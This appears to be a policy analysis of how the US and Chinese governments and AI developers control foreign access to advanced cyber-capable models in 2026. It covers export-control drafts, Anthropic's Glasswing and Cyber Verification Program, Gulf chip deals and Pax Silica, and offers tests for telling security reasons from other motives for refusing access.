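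The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of them. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way. Registration gives the ministry information but is not a licence. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had registered by 22 October and that the CCTV-linked account said AI companies could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual".

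The comment period ended on 15 November, and apparently no final list followed soon after. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described both the list of technologies and the scope of registration as unsettled. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

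Chinese developers had begun to adapt anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The draft may not be the only cause. Tencent's chief AI scientist said models were approaching the point where they could do real harm, and American companies had been restricting their own cyber models for months.

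### One request under each regime

Suppose Indonesia's cyber agency wants to test two unreleased models, one American and one Chinese. It asks each developer to let it query the model under supervision, and to provide a copy of the weights if the developer won't allow private testing.

| | United States, late 2026 | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | No licence needed unless a letter covers the model; the White House may object | No licence needed |
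| A copy of the weights | Diffusion rule's presumption of denial still on the books but not enforced | Licence needed if the model meets any threshold; registration already required |
| Published criteria | None for trusted partners | Draft thresholds |
| Right to a test | None | None |

Export law would not prevent an ordinary test of the Chinese developer's model, such as checking whether it refuses harmful requests in Indonesian. It might restrict a cyber test with the safeguards off, because the draft would ban the export of some technology for generating malicious code and require a licence for some tools that find software flaws. The draft's exclusion for queries should cover a remote test, but a cautious developer would probably ask the ministry first. The developer could also run the model in its own data centre in Jakarta, which may qualify for an automatic licence.

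If the Chinese developer refuses, the agency may be able to download the weights after the launch and test them without anyone's permission, but it shouldn't count on this. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the same uncertainty for Indian businesses that rely on Chinese models. Alibaba has already withheld its flagship model's weights, so the supply can shrink even before a rule requires it.

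The agency may have to wait for the American developer's model while the US government gets access first. If testing would otherwise start eight weeks before the launch, as in the earlier example, a 30-day wait leaves the agency just under four weeks. That is still enough time for a useful test and a warning to the country's banks. If the White House doesn't want Indonesia among the trusted partners, the agency loses all eight weeks. It can't find out which requirement it failed, and the executive order gives it no right it could enforce in court.

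The agency can at least ask the developer to state in writing whether it is refusing because of a licence requirement, a government request or its own policy. If a licence is required, there is an application procedure. If the government requested the refusal, the agency needs to make its case to Washington, because the developer isn't making the decision and improving the agency's security won't change its answer.

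## How to tell a security reason from another motive

If a developer answers the Indonesian agency's letter by citing security, the agency has to judge separately whether the security argument is sound and whether it is why the developer or the US government refused. An agency whose staff share one password is a bad place for a dangerous model, even if the refuser also hopes to win a trade concession from the agency's country. But the weak password practice doesn't prove that security was the reason for the refusal.

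A bad security argument doesn't prove a hidden motive. In June 2026 more than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the Trump administration to withdraw its order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*). If they were right, the order was a mistake, but officials may have sincerely believed that security required it.

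The four conditions for a refusal test whether the argument is sound. The motive also matters because the refused government can learn from it what would change the answer, such as better login keys or a different foreign policy.

### Four other explanations

A government may use access as leverage over other states, offering it to friendly ones and withholding it from those it wants to influence. This can work with any valuable model, even one that isn't dangerous.

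Commercial advantage is another possible motive. A developer might keep an unreleased product away from a government that funds a rival, or a government might steer foreign buyers towards its own industry. But commercial interest often favours wider access. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ran out, so every new partner was also a likely customer.

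Intelligence agencies have their own reason to limit foreign governments' access. They can use unrepaired flaws in a foreign ministry's software to break in, and a ministry that scans its software with a good model may find and fix those flaws. The Indian Express cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 June that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. A source told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. If the report is accurate, the US government has an interest in some states not repairing their software. That gives it a motive to limit their access, but doesn't show that this motive decided any refusal. Project Glasswing is evidence against a general policy of hoarding flaws, since its members look for flaws to fix them.

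The most innocent explanation for not giving a foreign government access is that the developer lacks the time or has no one to work with. Supporting a foreign tester takes engineers away from other work, and most countries have no institute that tests AI models, so the developer may not know whom to deal with.

### Five tests

Five questions help to separate these explanations:

1. **Does the refuser treat equally secure applicants alike?** The comparison should be between agencies that asked for the same form of access.
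2. **Does the control fit the stated threat?** The fit isn't always obvious. In late June, as Fortune reported, the US government freed Mythos 5 before Fable 5, which has more safeguards. This looks backwards, but only selected organisations were to use Mythos 5.
3. **Does the refusal yield to safeguards?** If an applicant removes the danger and the answer stays the same, the danger probably wasn't the reason.
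4. **Does the refuser publish its reasons, and can anyone else review them?** Evidence about spies may have to stay secret, but entry requirements rarely do.
5. **Does the refuser trade access for unrelated concessions?** A promise to guard the model is related to security. A promise to buy aircraft isn't.

| Test | Security | Alliance leverage | Commercial advantage | Intelligence use | Limited time or no testing body |
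|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Yes | No, friends come first | No, big customers come first and rivals last | No, likely targets come last | Yes, among agencies that need equally little help |
| Fit with the threat | Close | Loose; covers whatever the country values | Protects what a rival could copy or sell | Covers tests that would expose useful flaws | Covers whatever needs staff time; reports still available |
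| Yields to safeguards | Yes | No, yields to political alignment | No, yields to payment or a contract | Only once the flaws lose their value | No, yields to extra staff or an experienced partner |
| Published reasons | Requirements yes, some evidence no | Vague, to keep discretion | General talk of safety | Few or none | Yes, since they are easy to admit |
| Unrelated concessions | None | Diplomatic | Purchases or investment | Possibly shared intelligence | None |

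Some results are much more informative than others. What counts is how much more likely the result is under one explanation than under another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result under leverage ÷ chance of the result under security)

Suppose an observer considers only two explanations for a refusal, leverage and security, and thinks them equally likely. Secret criteria might accompany 90% of refusals made for leverage and 60% of those made for security, because officials keep both kinds quiet. Finding secret criteria would then multiply the odds of leverage by 1.5, raising its probability from 50% to only 60%. Suppose instead that the refusal ends the week after the country signs an unrelated investment deal, and that this happens in 60% of leverage cases and 5% of security cases. That would multiply the odds by 12, raising the probability from 50% to about 92%. These percentages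 are invented, but they show why secrecy alone is weak evidence of a hidden motive and a trade is strong evidence.

### Who got Mythos in June 2026

Anthropic declined to name the organisations that it added to Glasswing on 2 June, according to AFP's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026). The *Financial Times* got a list of countries from people familiar with the matter, which Goel, in *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos*, repeats:

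- **Asia and the Pacific:** India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand
- **Europe:** France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
- **North America:** Canada

NATO and ENISA also received invitations. All of the 14 countries except India and Switzerland had been on the diffusion rule's list of favoured destinations, and India is the only one in the Global South. The list of 14 may be nearly complete, because Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, and the United States and Britain would bring the total to 16.

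Anthropic's stated criterion for the new members was that a successful attack on their code "could be catastrophic", which has nothing to do with alliances. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose the group after several weeks of working with existing partners, the software industry and the US government, and it said it intended to expand its geographical reach "much further".

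Even without favouritism, this criterion would produce a list of mostly rich countries. The new members included Samsung, the payments network SWIFT and the securities settlement company Euroclear, and banks and factories around the world depend on such firms. But some public systems in the Global South are also large enough, such as Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, which has well over 100 million users. Brazil's absence from the list is worth asking Anthropic about, but it doesn't prove unequal treatment, because nobody has reported whether Brazil applied.

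India's admission is harder to interpret because the reports conflict. On 7 June The Indian Express named four public bodies that were "understood to have received" access. Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* explains what each one does:

- **The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre**, under the home ministry, leads the fight against cybercrime.
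- **CERT-In**, under the IT ministry, is the national cyber-response team.
- **The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre** guards power stations and similar sites. It belongs to the National Technical Research Organisation, an intelligence agency.
- **The Digital Intelligence Platform**, under the telecoms department, coordinates work against telecoms fraud.

A month later, the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, was still asking for access. On 3 July he said India was talking with "American counterparts" about joining Glasswing (IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026)). Ten days later he described a formal process still under negotiation and called US export restrictions a hurdle (IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026)). He estimated that the models CERT-In was using in the meantime had 60%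 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* reported only in November that CERT-In had "recently" received access. Krishnan's on-record account is better evidence than the anonymous one from June, so CERT-In probably waited about five months after the announcement.

Krishnan mentioned no failing in CERT-In's security. At least part of the obstacle was evidently in Washington, and better defences in New Delhi would not have removed that part. The June letter to Anthropic may explain some of the delay, although it named Mythos 5, not the older Mythos Preview. None of the reports says that Washington asked India for anything in return. But Outlook Business had reported in the spring that the request was part of wider bilateral talks, in which an unstated trade would be easy to make.

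On the whole, the June expansion looks like a security programme with limited places, run by a company that consults its own government. A preference for allies probably also played some part. In its April launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Keeping a lead is a strategic aim, and it could be a reason to exclude an agency in a non-allied country even if that agency were perfectly secure.

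### The Cyber Verification Program

In December 2026 Anthropic's head of global affairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, defended the limits on access at a conference in India. According to Rediff's *Why AI Models Need 'Extra Care' For Security And Sovereignty* (2026), he called Glasswing an "initial effort" and said that the company now had a better approach, a cyber verification programme. Anthropic had launched the expanded version on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes it as making "advanced cyber capabilities and reduced blocking classifiers available to qualifying security professionals". (The classifiers are the filters that stop most cyber work on the public models.)

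Organisations apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, gave these terms in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
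| Controls required | Multifactor login; access keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outgoing traffic | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, with delays because of high demand | None |
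| US government's role | None stated | None stated | Helps review every application |

The guide has no list of favoured countries. A government team that attacks its own systems to find weaknesses can apply for Red Team Access by naming its leader, stating its size, confirming that someone with authority approves each test, and giving one proof of skill, such as a certified tester or an edited report. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. A small cyber agency in Kenya could meet these terms, as we would expect if security were the real reason for the limits. The delays also support the explanation that Anthropic is short of time.

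The programme is for defending computer systems, and approval gives no right to examine a model before its launch. But it includes Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic hasn't made generally available, so an approved agency could use that model, with its biology filters still on, to look for security flaws in a national payment system.

Specialized Access does less well on the tests. Existing Glasswing members move into it without a new review for current models, so the mostly wealthy group chosen by June starts in the top tier. A new applicant from Brazil must satisfy the US government, which has its own intelligence and diplomatic interests. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

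Anthropic's explanation of its refusals has also become shorter. In October, the guide listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment it works in, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and "the risk that access could be compelled". The company also promised more caution with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. By December, the section for unsuccessful applicants no longer contained the list.

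Those reasons are sensible, and a refused applicant could have used them to argue its case. A law that lets a state seize a contractor's login creates a real risk of misuse in any country. But the rule about intelligence customers is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier choices. The company has reportedly worked with the NSA. Information Age reported that it also extended Glasswing to Australia's government in June, and that the country's signals intelligence agency welcomed the decision. If an intelligence link counts against an applicant from Jakarta but not one from Canberra, Anthropic needs another reason for treating them differently.

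Cuéllar was open about having more than one aim. He said that countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Turkey needed a say, and that trusted access included confidence that nobody would switch it off. He also supported export controls when the most advanced technology could help "non-democracies leap ahead". That last aim concerns the balance of power between states, so an agency can't satisfy it by improving its security.

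### The Gulf chip agreements

US chip policy is a clearer example of mixed motives. In May 2025, the week the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule, the president toured the Gulf and announced AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had been in the rule's middle group. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

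The United States eased the restriction in return for real safeguards, as the security explanation predicts. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to America's and to prevent the diversion of American technology, and the November approvals came with security and reporting requirements. But the Emirates also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own, which does nothing to prevent theft in the Emirates.

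The official defence is that American technology will become the world standard only if the United States exports it, and that supervised sales keep customers away from China. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, similarly told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026) that deploying American technology around the world was important even for US national security. The argument is reasonable, but it supports selling to Kenya as much as to the Emirates, and Kenya differs mainly in having far less money to invest in American data centres.

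The US government licensed certain Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The *Express Tribune* essay cites this deal as evidence that the controls are arbitrary. If the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, the payment does nothing to reduce that danger.

These agreements concern chips, and neither gave a Gulf government the right to test an unreleased model. But they show that US officials will combine security and economic conditions in the same negotiation. A government seeking to test a model should therefore ask for the two kinds of conditions in separate lists.

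### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

Pax Silica is a US-led group, launched in December 2025, whose members cooperate on the supply of chips, critical minerals and other AI inputs. Its declaration isn't binding. Members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and Hudson Institute describes Qatar and the Emirates as the eighth and ninth signatories. India joined later. In June 2026, 35 countries, including some outside the group, signed a related US document, the AI Opportunity Statement.

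China offers an alternative. On 17 June its foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a new AI organisation while the G7 was discussing access to American models for "trusted partners" (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). The World AI Cooperation Organisation began in July with 29 founding members, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan had joined the American group three weeks earlier.

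The US State Department then drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to Outlook Business. A country that joined China's organisation could lose its place in Pax Silica. In August Al Manassa reported that the department had not sent the letter and that the draft was not a binding decision. The department later said publicly that countries can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", according to Business Standard.

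The Jerusalem Post reports that an anonymous US official defended the draft to Reuters in similar terms. The official found it difficult to see how a country could "credibly position themselves as trusted partners" in one system while joining a rival designed by China. The security argument behind this is that members of a supply-chain group may learn where chips are scarce or which mine is about to get investment, and a country that works closely with Beijing might pass that on. If the Chinese organisation placed its staff inside a member's AI testing unit, China would have a real channel for espionage.

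But membership alone doesn't create such a channel. Indonesia could attend the Chinese organisation's meetings on standards without giving any foreigner access to its cyber agency. A control designed for this threat would ban shared staff, networks or test results, and a country could comply while belonging to both groups. The American warning is about a "competing vision", which safeguards at the agency can't address.

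Other statements also suggest that leverage is a motive. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the project, told *Politico* that aligned policies would help to "block China's Belt and Road Initiative", which builds ports, roads and railways abroad (Gizmodo). New India Abroad reports that the group will also promote "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", while the United States resists foreign regulation it considers burdensome. That goal is separate from security, because a country might guard a model perfectly and still want stricter AI laws.

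The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* suggests a commercial motive, pointing out that cheap Chinese models have been taking customers from American companies. That motive could explain pressure to choose American suppliers, but it is a poor explanation for withholding American models from customers who want them.

Alliance leverage is therefore the best explanation of the warning, and US officials barely hide it. Governments often attach political conditions to membership of international groups, and this needn't be improper. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political commentator Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that it should force countries to choose. The warning concerns membership of Pax Silica, however, and nobody has reported that the State Department extended it to tests of unreleased models.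 If it did, refusing a government access to those tests would need a justification other than security.

### A poor fit with North and South

Some of the evidence suggests a simple division between North and South. No Global South country was on the diffusion rule's list, India was the only Global South country named in the June expansion, and none is known to have an agreement for pre-release testing.

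There are important exceptions, however. The diffusion rule put wealthy countries such as Switzerland in the same group as Kenya, and in 2026 Washington twice moved to restrict British testers. Meanwhile, India got Mythos, and two Gulf states got chips. (Whether rich Gulf monarchies belong to the Global South is disputed, but they are hardly part of the North.) Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Business Standard, wrote that for countries such as Britain and Germany, access "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

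A country's usefulness to Washington explains this pattern better than its region does. India offers a huge market and a counterweight to China, and the Gulf states offer capital and energy. Most poorer countries have less to bargain with, so a system that rewards bargaining power will exclude them even if nobody intends to exclude the South. The result for a health ministry in Malawi is much the same whether or not the exclusion is intended, but if bargaining power is the cause, criteria that apply to each agency would help Malawi more than a seat reserved for its region.

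Some people in the affected countries suspect other motives. The *Express Tribune* essay argues that rules a single Commerce Department memo can rewrite are "leverage" rather than rules. Its main evidence is the speed of the June cut-off, which would worry a Nigerian company that had built its product on an American model. But a frightened security official might also order a sudden reversal, so this evidence is weaker than the essay suggests. The 15% payment is much stronger evidence for its case.

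Others object mainly to having to choose between the two groups. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country "should be able to be part of both." Dana Masalimova, a scholar and former Kazakh diplomat, told reporters, "We don't want this binary choice." The choice would be expensive for many countries, since China has funded projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, an American research lab.

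Officials who want access often accept some restriction. Sharaf described the Emirates' goal as autonomy through work with "trusted partners", which implies that not everyone qualifies. Krishnan treated India's negotiation as a formal process to complete, and had CERT-In use the wait as a "dry run". He needed Washington's agreement, so his politeness doesn't prove that he found the reasons convincing. CERT-In's behaviour after it got Mythos is better evidence, because it limited itself to small experiments to avoid exposing sensitive data to a model on somebody else's servers. An agency this careful with its own data can hardly object when a developer asks how it will guard the model.

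### An offer that separates the explanations

A refused government can make an offer that removes the security problem and use the response to work out the motive, rather than relying on leaks and speeches. Kenya's cyber agency, for instance, could ask only for supervised queries on the developer's computers, meet every control in Anthropic's Red Team tier, pay for the engineers' time, and let an institute the developer already trusts run the test.

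A developer worried about security would negotiate the details, perhaps asking for fewer users or a narrower target. A developer that was only short of staff should welcome the payment and the experienced partner. Objecting to the particular software Kenya wanted to scan, but not to a language test, would be some evidence of an intelligence interest, though a fear that Kenya would misuse the flaws could lead to the same objection. If the reply came from a diplomat and mentioned the Chinese organisation or a mining contract, the agency could stop buying login keys and pass the file to its foreign ministry. An unexplained refusal wouldn't prove any of these motives, but the refuser would then have to name a danger that none of the offered conditions addresses.
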